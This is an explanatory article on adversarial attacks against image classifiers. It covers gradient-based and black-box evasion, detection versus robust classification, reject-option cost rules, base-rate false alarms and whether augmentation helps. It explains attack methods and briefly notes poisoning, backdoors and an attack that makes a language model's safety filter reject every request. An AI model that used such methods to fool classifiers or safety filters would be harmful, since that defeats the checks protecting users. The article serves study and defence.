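# Classifying or detecting adversarial inputs, and why training on natural variation does not stop attacks

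## What is a test-time evasion attack, and what counts as a defence?

A test-time evasion attack is a deliberate change to an input that causes a trained machine-learning classifier to mislabel it. The attacker changes only the input, not the classifier. For example, an attacker might add words to a spam email, put stickers on a road sign, or spread a faint pattern over the pixels of a photograph. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In the image cases that researchers study most, a person still sees the original object and often notices no change.

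A defender can respond in two ways. Robust classification gives the altered input its correct label. Detection flags the input as attacked, so that the system rejects it or handles it differently. Both differ from coping with natural variation, such as rotation, poor lighting or sensor noise, which is not chosen to fool the model.

The problem is older than modern neural networks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces early instances to 1988 and to work on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently showed how to compute such attacks efficiently. One group's paper, *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017), altered a handwritten 3 until a classifier classified it as a 7, and got malicious PDF files past malware detectors.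 Adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to evade the simplest detector. The other group's paper, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), coined the term "adversarial example". The group found one with barely visible changes for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

### Classifiers, scores and loss

A classifier takes a list of numbers and returns one of a fixed set of labels. For a scanned digit, the numbers might be the brightness values of 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels and the labels the digits 0 to 9. *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification* (Miller, Xiang and Kesidis, 2019) describes the usual design, in which the classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. This divides the possible inputs into regions, one per label. The decision boundary between two classes is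 the set of inputs at which their scores tie for highest. An evasion attack moves an input across a boundary without changing what the input depicts.

Neural networks commonly turn the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Training adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal parameters, to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong the output is. A standard choice is the cross-entropy loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label. On a picture of a 5, the loss is about 0.01 if the network gives "5" a probability of 0.99, and about 4.6 if it gives "5" a probability of 0.01. Ordinary training lowers the average loss over the training examples, but it doesn't require the network to perform well on every input close to them.

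An attacker with access to the training data can also mount a poisoning attack, inserting or modifying training examples so that the trained model is faulty. Miller and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single poisoned example raised a classifier's error rate on handwritten digits from 2–5% to 15–20%. Evasion, by contrast, begins only after training has ended and leaves the model unchanged. Backdoor attacks combine the two: the attacker first poisons the training set with a trigger pattern and later adds the same pattern to test inputs.

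### Perturbations and budgets

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. It needs a limit, because otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a 5 with a picture of a 6, and "6" would then be the right answer. Researchers therefore choose a measure of distance and a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), which is the largest distance the attacker may move the input. As Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), this assumes that a small enough change does not alter the true class.

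Work on images mostly uses two distances. The l-infinity distance is the largest change to any one pixel value. The l2 distance is the straight-line length of the whole change, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value.

Image files usually store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1, so one step is 1/255. An l-infinity budget of 8/255 lets the attacker move every value at once by up to eight steps in either direction, so a value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, and moving them all by the full eight steps produces an l2 distance of about 1.74. The usual l2 budget for such images is 0.5. An attacker could use all of it to move a single value by half its range, or spread it evenly and move every value by a little over two steps.

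These budgets are convenient to study but describe real attackers poorly. Someone disguising malware can make large changes as long as the malware still works. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers searched 4,600 web pages that had left a commercial phishing detector uncertain and identified 100 adversarial examples. The people behind those pages had cropped, masked or blurred images without computing anything. Carlini and colleagues concede that the small-change setting is "highly limited". They defend it by arguing that a model that fails there will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks too, although success there implies nothing about how the model would perform against those attacks.

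### How a gradient guides the attack

An attacker who knows the network's weights can calculate, for each pixel, whether making it slightly brighter would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. The list of these slopes is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. Training uses the same calculus in the opposite way: it holds the images fixed and changes the weights to bring the loss down. The attacker holds the weights fixed and changes the image to push the loss up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, put this into one formula, the fast gradient sign method:

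x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here *x* is the original image, *y* its correct label, θ the weights, *J* the loss and *x′* the adversarial example. ∇ₓ*J* is the list of slopes, and "sign" keeps only whether each one is positive or negative. With ε = 8/255, the attacker changes every pixel by eight steps, brightening those with a positive slope and darkening those with a negative slope. Each change has little effect on its own, but they all raise the loss.

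This single step is often enough. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images of handwritten digits with a budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits easy for people to read. One neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Stronger attacks repeat the step. Projected gradient descent takes many steps, recomputes the gradient after each one and moves the image back to the edge of the budget whenever a step overshoots. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) calls it the most popular attack of this type. An attacker who wants one particular wrong label can instead lower the loss for that label, which is called a targeted attack.

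### What the attacker knows

Whether an attacker can compute a gradient directly depends on what they know about the system. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the weights. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how it works but can submit inputs and see the outputs, which may be a full set of scores or only the final label. A grey-box attacker falls in between and may know, for instance, the network's architecture but not its weights.

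An attacker can evade a model without knowing its weights. An attacker who sees the model's scores can estimate its gradients by making small changes to the input and measuring how the scores change. Searching along the decision boundary requires only the model's labels. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it, and submit the results to the real target, because adversarial examples often transfer between models. Biggio and colleagues trained substitutes on 100 samples labelled by the target, and evaded the target almost as often as an attacker with perfect knowledge did.

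An attacker might know everything about a classifier but nothing about the detector in front of it, and researchers disagree about how much weight to give that case. Miller and colleagues consider it plausible that attackers will obtain full knowledge of a classifier, but less plausible that they will also know the detector. Carlini and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when its design is public, and see "very limited utility" in testing a defence against attackers who ignore it. They ask for adaptive evaluation, in which the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it. Their argument is about what a test can establish, rather than which attackers are likely. A good result against an unaware attacker shows how a defence performs only until attackers discover it.

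### Two answers to an altered 5

Suppose somebody writes a 5, and an attacker changes the scanned image so that an undefended classifier outputs "3". A system built for robust classification should still output "5", while one built for detection should output "attacked". For detection, the designer gives the classifier a reject option, which is an extra output for declining to label an image.

A recipient who gets the answer "5" learns which digit the writer meant but not that someone tampered with the image, while one who gets "attacked" learns only of the tampering. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, add that some altered digits are no longer clearly legible even to people, and that "don't know" may then be the most reasonable output. Their system looks for signs of an attack first and classifies the image only if it finds none.

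Robust classification relies mainly on adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples recomputed as its parameters change, whereas detectors typically check for statistical anomalies in the input or in the network's internal activations.

### Measuring success

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under every attack within the budget. If a model labels 930 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attacker finds a successful perturbation for 180 of those 930, the model's clean accuracy is 93% and its estimated robust accuracy is 75%.

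The second figure is an estimate, because checking every permitted perturbation is computationally infeasible for large networks. Testers instead run attacks and count the inputs that the model still classifies correctly. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) point out in *RobustBench* that this gives an upper bound, since a better attack can lower the figure but never raise it. Weak attacks have made many defences look more robust than they are. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by hand. It contains two self-adjusting versions of projected gradient descent, one attack that seeks the smallest perturbation that changes the label, and one black-box attack that uses no gradients. When they used it to retest more than 50 published models, nearly all scored lower than their papers had reported, 13 of them by more than 10%.

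Systems that can reject inputs need a different measure. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, defines what amounts to robust accuracy with detection. This is the share of test inputs for which the system classifies the clean version correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every attacked version within the budget. The condition on clean inputs prevents a system from scoring perfectly by rejecting everything. In the example above, suppose a detector rejects every misleading version of 100 of the 180 vulnerable images. The count rises from 750 to 850. If the detector also rejects the clean versions of 40 of those 850, the count falls to 810, or 81%.

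Papers on detectors more often report the true positive rate, which is the share of attacked inputs that the detector flags, and the false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs that it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold flags more of both kinds of input, so researchers often plot one rate against the other and report the area under the curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. The results depend on which attack produced the test inputs. A detector that flags 95% of one attack's output may flag far less of another's, and an attacker needs only one version of an input to go unflagged.

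### Natural variation and the standard benchmarks

Natural variation covers changes not chosen to fool the model, such as rotation, scaling, lighting, blur and sensor noise. The usual remedy is data augmentation, which adds altered copies of training examples to the training set with their original labels, so a 5 tilted by ten degrees is still labelled 5. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that augmentation normally uses changes expected in the test data, while adversarial examples are inputs unlikely to occur naturally.

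The two problems also need different measures. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, define robustness to corruption as average accuracy over many kinds of damage, and adversarial robustness as accuracy in the worst case. An average can hide the worst case almost completely. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one random variation in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure. An attacker who searches for it may still find it. In tests on handwritten digits by Szegedy and colleagues, accuracy was 51% under random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but zero under computed perturbations about a sixteenth as large.

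Most of the evidence comes from a handful of public datasets:

- MNIST contains small grey images of handwritten digits.
- CIFAR-10 contains colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes. The standard budgets are 8/255 in l-infinity distance and 0.5 in l2 distance.
- ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes, usually with an l-infinity budget of 4/255.
- ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C apply common corruptions to test images from those two datasets. ImageNet-C has 15 types, from fog to motion blur, at five levels of severity.

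RobustBench is a public leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on image classifiers under these budgets and ranks them separately on common corruptions. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 of RobustBench's adversarially trained models with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 has a clean accuracy of 93.6%, almost six points below the best ordinary model's 99.5%. Its robust accuracy is 75.28%, so attacks make even this model misclassify about one in five of the images it would otherwise get right. Detectors have had no comparable benchmark. Tramèr noted in 2022 that they lacked both strong evaluation guidelines and a baseline that had held up over time, which makes their published results harder to judge.

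## When does a defender need the right label, and when an alarm?

Robust accuracy with detection counts an attacked input as a success if the system either labels it correctly or rejects it. The people who rely on the system may value those outcomes differently. A bank can pay a tampered cheque if the system reads the amount correctly, but after an alarm it has to find out the amount some other way. A guard at a door with a face scanner mostly needs the alarm.

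Miller and colleagues argued in 2017 that research on defences too often treats finding the correct label as the goal, and they extended the argument in their 2019 survey. Their argument depends on who sent the input and who receives the answer.

### Who sent the input, and who receives the answer?

An altered digital image can reach a classifier in two ways. In the first, an honest person sends the image and an attacker intercepts and changes it. Suppose a clinic sends a scan to an outside diagnostic service, and someone on the network alters it. The clinic still wants to know what the original scan showed, so a classifier that gets it right despite the change is useful. But it helps only if the correct answer reaches the clinic, and an attacker who also controls the reply can replace a correct diagnosis with a wrong one.

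The other way is for the attacker to supply the image. The attacker takes any labelled picture from a private collection, alters it until the classifier mislabels it, and submits it. The correct label helps no one, because the attacker already knows it and nobody else was waiting for it, but an alarm alerts the operator to the attack. Miller and colleagues conclude that correctly classifying an attacked input is worthwhile only when an honest party sent it and the intended recipient gets the answer.

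A correct label would be most useful against an attacker who tampers with images in transit, but even there the case for robust classification is limited. In 2019 Miller and colleagues pointed out that standard encryption would defeat this attack, so operators can often prevent it. They also noticed that an interceptor usually doesn't know the true label. If the classifier would have mislabeled the original image, the attacker may accidentally correct the error by changing the output.

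### Attackers whose inputs still need a label

Whether a defender needs the right label depends on who uses it, and the sender's honesty is a poor guide to that. If an attacker submits a picture that nobody cares about, the right label doesn't matter. But when a spammer disguises a message, the recipient still needs the filter to label it correctly. Malware scanning and content moderation are similar. *RedHerring Attack* (Rusert, 2025) describes a website where a classifier screens posts, a detector checks the accepted ones for signs of tampering, and a human moderator looks at whatever the detector flags. The website acts on the label even when an attacker wrote the post.

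An alarm may be nearly as useful as the correct label in systems such as spam filters. A filter can quarantine a message it flags as disguised, just as it would one it labels spam. The correct label is more useful when honest people also trigger the detector, for example by using unusual spellings, because someone then has to separate their messages from the spam.

Physical attacks are a harder problem for the argument. The 2019 analysis excludes them, giving a defaced road sign as an example. The 2017 paper treated an altered sign as a kind of interception, which seems the better reading because the highway authority is an honest sender and the car is the intended recipient. By the argument's own criterion, the right label then has value. But the remedies for digital tampering don't work here, because encryption cannot protect a metal sign and a second photograph will show the same stickers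 as the first.

### What "don't know" is worth

Sometimes there is no right label to recover, as with the altered digits that Miller and colleagues found ambiguous even to people. The attack changes relatively few pixels by a large amount, which leaves the images speckled. If the digit was originally a 5, marking a classifier wrong for not outputting "5" would test it on what the image showed before the attack, which the altered image no longer shows.

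The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons for a model to decline to answer. Ambiguity rejection covers inputs for which the model cannot reliably tell the labels apart, such as a digit halfway between a 3 and a 5. Novelty rejection covers inputs too unlike the training data, and the survey lists adversarial examples among the possible causes. The distinction matters for a face scanner trained to recognize only a company's employees. A stranger disguised as an employee has no correct label in that system, and making the scanner better at telling employees apart would not supply one.

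A rejection is also useful because it can trigger a precaution. Miller and colleagues suggest that a car which detects an attack on its image recognition should slow down, pull over and wait for instructions. A voice-controlled machine could enter a sleep mode in which it can do no damage. A hospital could scan the patient again and diagnose from the new image. An online service could block the suspected attacker or ask for further authentication. All these responses replace a risky action with a cautious one, so their value depends on the drawbacks of the cautious action.

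### When is it cheaper to reject?

A simple rule compares the costs. Let a correct answer cost nothing, a wrong answer cost 1 and a rejection cost *c*. For a given input, let *p* be the probability that the most likely label is correct. Answering is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so its average cost is 1 − *p*. Rejecting costs *c* whatever the true label is. Rejecting is therefore cheaper when

1 − p > c, or equivalently p < 1 − c.

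This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who wrote *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose misreading a digit on a cheque costs a bank $200 on average and asking a clerk to look costs $2. Then *c* is 2/200 = 0.01, and the system should answer only when at least 99% sure.

The rule also shows when a reject option is useless. With two possible labels, the likelier one is right at least half the time, so rejecting an input never helps if doing so is more than half as bad as an error. With ten digits, the likeliest label is right at least one time in ten, so the limit rises from half to nine-tenths.

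Some errors usually do more harm than others. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) gives the general rule, in which the classifier picks the label with the lowest expected loss and rejects the input only if that loss exceeds the loss from rejecting. Suppose a car gives a 10% probability to a stop sign ahead. Driving through a stop sign has a loss of 100, stopping needlessly has a loss of 2, and asking a remote operator has a loss of 5. The expected loss is 10 for driving on and 1.8 for stopping, so the car should treat the object as a stop sign without asking the operator, even though it is probably something else.

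Costs like these can be hard to state because a missed tumour and ten minutes of a radiologist's time have no common unit. Franc and colleagues explain that a designer can instead set a maximum error rate among answered inputs and answer as many as possible, or set the share of inputs to answer and minimise the errors. They prove that both approaches lead to the same kind of strategy as Chow's, which is to rank the inputs by expected cost and reject those above a threshold.

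The cost of rejection can also vary from one input to the next. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes the rule with a separate cost *c*(*x*) for each input *x*. Stopping a car might do almost no harm in an empty car park but a great deal on a motorway.

The bigger difficulty under attack is knowing *p*. Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are true, and Hendrickx and colleagues warn that the rule isn't appropriate when the probabilities are only estimates. An attacker makes those estimates badly wrong. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a network that was so confident in its wrong answers that a system rejecting every answer below 95% confidence would have accepted many of them.

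The defender therefore needs separate evidence that an input is under attack, which a detector provides. Let *q* be the probability that a flagged input is an attack. If attacks always succeed and the classifier is otherwise right, answering a flagged input has an expected loss of *q*, and rejecting it has a loss of *c*. Rejecting is better when *q* is greater than *c*. The value of *q* depends on more than the detector's quality.

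### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a system receives 1,000,000 inputs, and attackers have altered 100 of them. Its detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%.

| | Attacked inputs | Clean inputs | All inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 9,999 | 10,089 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,901 | 989,911 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms come from attacks, so *q* is about 0.9%. An attack is still 89 times as likely after an alarm as before it. By the rule above, rejecting flagged inputs is worthwhile only if an error is more than about 112 times as harmful as a rejection.

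Catching all 100 attacks would raise *q* only to about 1%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would help much more, leaving about 100 false alarms, so that nearly half the alarms would be real. The frequency of attacks matters just as much. If attackers had altered 100,000 of the inputs, the original detector would raise 90,000 true alarms and 9,000 false ones, making *q* about 91%. A detector with the same true and false positive rates can therefore be useful on a spam filter, where attacks are common, and nearly useless on a photo-sorting service, where they are rare.

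Security engineers met this problem long before researchers built detectors for adversarial examples. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) considered a small computer network that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. The figures are assumptions, but whenever attacks are rare, even a low false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Axelsson expected that staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms, and mentioned old advice to burglars to beat alarm systems in the daytime, when the guards are used to false alarms.

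Miller and colleagues note that one classifier may serve both honest users and attackers, and they recommend a false positive rate low enough to keep the service working for honest users. In 2019 they added that detection may be impractical in some applications if catching enough attacks means rejecting too many clean inputs. They give no figure for "too many", and Chow's rule suggests why no single figure would fit every case. The same 10,089 alarms would be a minor nuisance if each asked a customer for a second password, but a serious hazard if each stopped a car in traffic.

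### When the attacker wants a rejection

So far a rejection has counted as a success for the defender. But an attacker who wants to deny people a service may prefer a rejection to a wrong label.

In July 2023, members of Safe Street Rebel, a group that opposes cars, disabled driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their hoods. Mission Local (2023) reported that Waymo and Cruise cars treated the cones as signs of an emergency and stopped. KQED described one car whose side lights flashed orange before it sat motionless in the street. The group posted a video inviting others to join in, and Fortune (2023) noted that the "Week of Cone" came just before a hearing on whether the two companies could expand their services. The cones were real, and the activists exploited the cars' cautious response to them, so a more accurate classifier would not have prevented the disruption.

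Attackers can do the same to a detector with a program. Rusert wrote one that finds the words in a text that matter most to the classifier, then tries adding other words beside them to find additions that trigger the detector but leave the classifier's label correct. A moderator who checks the alarm then sees that the post was labelled correctly, so the detector appears to be wrong. Enough of these alarms waste moderators' time and may lead the company to switch the detector off.

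Rusert tested this on news articles and film reviews with three detectors. Their accuracy fell by 39, 62 and 39 percentage points on average, while the classifiers became slightly more accurate. In one pairing, the detector flagged about 91% of the altered reviews, although the classifier labelled 98.9% of them correctly. These alarms were arguably correct, since someone had tampered with the text, but that may not matter much to an overworked moderator. A check based on the classifier's confidence recovered much of the lost detector accuracy without retraining either model.

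*LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) describes a similar weakness in language models. An attacker can insert short, harmless-looking text into the template that wraps a user's requests, causing the model's safety filter to reject all of them.

Rejections can also help an attacker who still wants a wrong label. Miller and colleagues suggested in 2017 that rejecting an attacked input might be the response that reveals least about the classifier. Two years later they warned that an open "don't know" reveals something about the detector, because the attacker can submit inputs, see which ones it catches and adjust. Rusert's program depends on this kind of access, since it needs the detector's label and score for each attempt. Miller and colleagues advise against answering "don't know" wherever an attacker might receive that answer, but then an honest user whose input is rejected by mistake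 also gets some other answer and isn't told of the rejection.

### Which applications favour which strategy?

Alarms suit **authentication** because letting in an impostor usually costs far more than turning away a genuine user, who can try again. Suppose a false login costs a bank $5,000 and asking for an extra security code costs it $1 in customers' time. That ratio of 5,000 to 1 is well above 112, so the bank should act on every alarm in the table, even though more than 99% of them are false. Asking for a code is safer than locking the account, because attackers could easily trigger a lock to shut out the owner.

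**Spam and malware filters** need both the right label and an alarm. The recipient depends on the label, and quarantine is a reasonable response to an alarm. Because these filters tend to face many attackers, their alarms are more credible than in the example with 100 attacks in a million. The main drawback is that the filter holds back some legitimate mail or software, so a way to review the quarantine matters more here than naming the exact kind of attack.

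In **medical screening**, an alarm is better than robust classification as long as the patient can wait and false alarms are few. The clinic receiving the answer is honest and needs a correct diagnosis for the patient, but a repeat scan can provide one more reliably than a guess at what the altered image used to show. Miller and colleagues say that a radiologist should not try to diagnose from an attacked image. If the intruder is still on the hospital's network, the second scan is no safer than the first, and staff have to deal with the intrusion before they trust any image.

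**Driving** depends most on the right label. A car has to act within seconds, a defaced sign stays defaced, and even to pull over safely the car must recognise lanes, kerbs and other vehicles. Stopping to ask for help is a sensible last resort for one car. It works much less well when many cars do it at once, as happened in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city.

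No attacker was involved. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote team to confirm the choice. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. So many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and waiting cars added to the congestion. Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and did not look like a fault in the cars' software. In Chow's terms, the cost of a rejection rose with the number of other cars rejecting at once, which a threshold set for one car at a time doesn't capture. Waymo paused its service, then began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively".

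## Does training on natural variation protect against an attacker?

A car needs to classify a road sign correctly even when someone has defaced it. Developers can use data augmentation to prepare the car's classifier for fog, glare and tilted signs, but this training barely protects against deliberate attacks. In experiments since 2019, networks have learned to handle nearly all the natural changes in a test and have still misclassified nearly all the attacked images. Adversarial training helps with some natural changes, such as noise and blur, but makes others, such as low contrast, harder to handle.

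### Ten kinds of variation and four attacks

In *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019), Laugros, Caplier and Ospici trained some networks on natural variation and others on adversarial examples, then tested each network on both. They sorted ImageNet photographs into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish) with 10,000 images in each. Most of their figures are for ResNet-18, a common image network with 18 layers. When trained without augmentation, it labelled 83% of clean test images correctly. They reached the same conclusions with the larger ResNet-50.

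They began with 17 kinds of natural variation and cut the list to ten. They dropped two that hardly affected the network, including JPEG compression. They also kept only one of three kinds of noise and one of four kinds of blur, because training on one kind of noise or blur protected against the others. For example, a network trained on speckle noise did almost as well on salt-and-pepper noise. Every kind except vertical flips came in a range of strengths, from where accuracy started to drop to where the change became visually disturbing to people.

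Their robustness score compares a network's accuracy under a change with its own clean accuracy:

robustness score = accuracy under the change ÷ clean accuracy

A score of 1 means the change did not reduce accuracy. The standard network scored 0.72 on colour changes, so its accuracy fell from 83% to about 60%. Because the score is a ratio, a bad network can still score well. One that answered "dog" to everything would be right on a fifth of the images with or without the change, so it would score 1.

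Training on all ten kinds raised the mean score for natural variation from 0.85 to 0.97. The colour score rose from 0.72 to 0.96, and even the lowest score, for vertical flips, was 0.92. Because this network had been trained on every kind of variation in the test, Laugros and colleagues also trained networks that each left out one kind. Most of the benefit came from training on the particular kind being tested. The network trained without Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value by a small random amount, scored 0.83 on it, barely above the standard network's 0.81 and well below the 0.96 of the network trained with it.

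Next came the attacks. Laugros and colleagues used the fast gradient sign method, projected gradient descent, and a targeted version of each that pushes the image towards the label the network considers least likely. They drew the l-infinity budget at random for each image, from about 1 to 13 brightness steps. These are the robustness scores against an attacker who knows the weights:

| Training | One step | One step, targeted | Many steps | Many steps, targeted |
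|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| All ten natural variations | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Projected gradient descent | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.85 |

Augmentation with ten kinds of natural variation improved no score by more than 0.01. The attacks used are weaker than AutoAttack, so the adversarially trained network's scores might fall under a better test. A better test would not change the conclusion about the augmented network, because it failed even against these weaker attacks.

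The augmented network did no better than the standard one against an attacker who lacked the weights. Laugros and colleagues computed the same four attacks on a different network, then tested the resulting inputs on these networks. The standard network scored 0.68, 0.70, 0.73 and 0.95, and the augmented one scored 0.67, 0.68, 0.73 and 0.95. The adversarially trained networks all scored at least 0.93.

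### Does better augmentation help?

Ten hand-picked changes may be too few, or the wrong ones. Some later work with stronger augmentation found a small benefit against attacks.

In *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 with heavy Gaussian noise on half the images. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on clean images hardly changed. Gaussian noise is one of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but accuracy still rose from 42.3% to 47.1% when they excluded the noise categories.

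They then attacked the network, mainly to check that noise training had not made it more vulnerable. Under an l-infinity budget of 0.001, its accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 18.1% for the standard network and 58.5% for an adversarially trained one. That budget is a quarter of one brightness step, which an ordinary image file would round away, and the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is almost 16 times as large. Noise training moved the decision boundary slightly further from the images, but not far enough to hinder an attacker with a normal budget.

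Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *PixMix*, tested several kinds of augmentation at a more realistic budget. Their own method, PixMix, blends training photographs with fractals and with computer-generated patterns that strongly activate a network's neurons. They compared it with popular alternatives. Cutout blanks out a square of the image, Mixup blends two images and their labels, AutoAugment searches for a good combination of edits, and AugMix blends several randomly edited copies of one image. The attack was 20 steps of projected gradient descent with a budget of 2/255, a quarter of the standard one for CIFAR-10. These are the error rates on that dataset:

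| Training | Error on natural corruptions | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Random crops and flips only | 26.4% | 91.3% |
| Cutout | 25.9% | 96.0% |
| AutoAugment | 22.2% | 95.1% |
| Mixup | 21.0% | 93.3% |
| AugMix | 12.4% | 86.8% |
| PixMix | 9.5% | 82.1% |

PixMix removed almost two thirds of the errors on corrupted images but only a tenth of the errors under attack. Cutout, AutoAugment and Mixup all reduced errors on corrupted images but increased errors under attack. On ImageNet, an attack with the same budget reduced every method's accuracy to zero, so PixMix's modest gain on small images did not carry over to large ones.

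*IPMix* (Huang, Bao and colleagues, 2023), a successor, mixes fractals into whole images and into patches of them. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, it had an error rate of 26.6% on corrupted images and 91.3% under projected gradient descent. The team describes this in the abstract as a significant improvement in robustness to adversarial perturbations. The error rate under attack was the lowest among the methods they compared, but the network still got more than nine in ten attacked images wrong.

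The same comparison shows that corruption error predicts attack error poorly. AutoAugment had a corruption error of 38.4% and an attack error of 97.8%. Manifold Mixup, which blends images inside the network, had a much higher corruption error, 51.3%, but a somewhat lower attack error, 93.4%.

### Are the latest corruption-robust models any safer?

Accuracy on natural corruptions has kept rising. *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (Siedel, Regmi and colleagues, December 2025) reports 93.54% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, compared with 92.78% for the previous best method, NoisyMix, and about 72% for the paper's own baseline without the extra augmentation. The new model labelled 97.01% of clean images correctly, so corruption lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 points on average.

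They add computer-generated images to the training set and repaint some pictures in the styles of various paintings. They also make random edits, erase patches and add noise. Repainting destroys surface texture, which they think forces the network to rely on the shapes of objects.

Siedel and colleagues do not report testing their model against attacks. Their generated images came from a project on adversarial training, and they point out that all the top models in RobustBench's attack ranking also use generated images. The top models in its corruption ranking had used only rule-based edits. Generated images can therefore be used to train for robustness to either corruptions or attacks, but unlike Siedel and colleagues' model, the models that lead the attack ranking also train on adversarial examples.

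Recent work on larger images has a similar focus. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for filters in a network's first layers whose output changes little when an image is corrupted. Early in training, they keep those filters and replace the rest with shuffled and flipped copies of the ones they kept. This raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 42.7%, or to 46.3% with strong augmentation. The paper's eight main benchmarks all consist of natural corruptions. Yang and colleagues say that findings about features and attacks may not apply to fog or blur, because those change the whole image in a structured way.

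The evidence about attacks on these newer models is therefore indirect. PixMix and IPMix were also among the best of their time on corruptions, and attacks with small budgets defeated both. Nothing in the newer recipes is designed to resist attacks, so a much better result would be surprising. Running AutoAttack on the 93.54% model would show whether that model does better.

### What does adversarial training do to natural variation?

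Laugros and colleagues also ran their comparison the other way and tested adversarially trained networks on the ten natural changes. The mean score hardly moved. It was 0.85 for the standard network and 0.84 or 0.85 for each of the four adversarially trained ones. The individual scores moved a great deal, as the network trained with projected gradient descent shows:

| Natural change | Standard training | Adversarial training |
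|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Vertical flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Obstruction | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training greatly improved performance on noise and blur but reduced it by a comparable amount on changes in contrast, translation and brightness. The mean stayed level because the gains and losses on this particular list happened to cancel.

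Results looked much worse when Rusak and colleagues tested published, adversarially trained models on ImageNet-C. Accuracy dropped from 39.2% to 29.1% for a ResNet-50 and from 45.0% to 35.0% for a ResNet-152, with especially large losses on fog and low contrast.

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) reached a more favourable conclusion about adversarial training in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They suspected that earlier teams had tested models built for large perturbation budgets, so they trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with a range of budgets. Standard training gave about 74.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Adversarial training raised this to 82.7% at a budget of 1/255 and 83.4% at a small l2 budget of 0.1, but lowered it to 73.8% at the usual 8/255.

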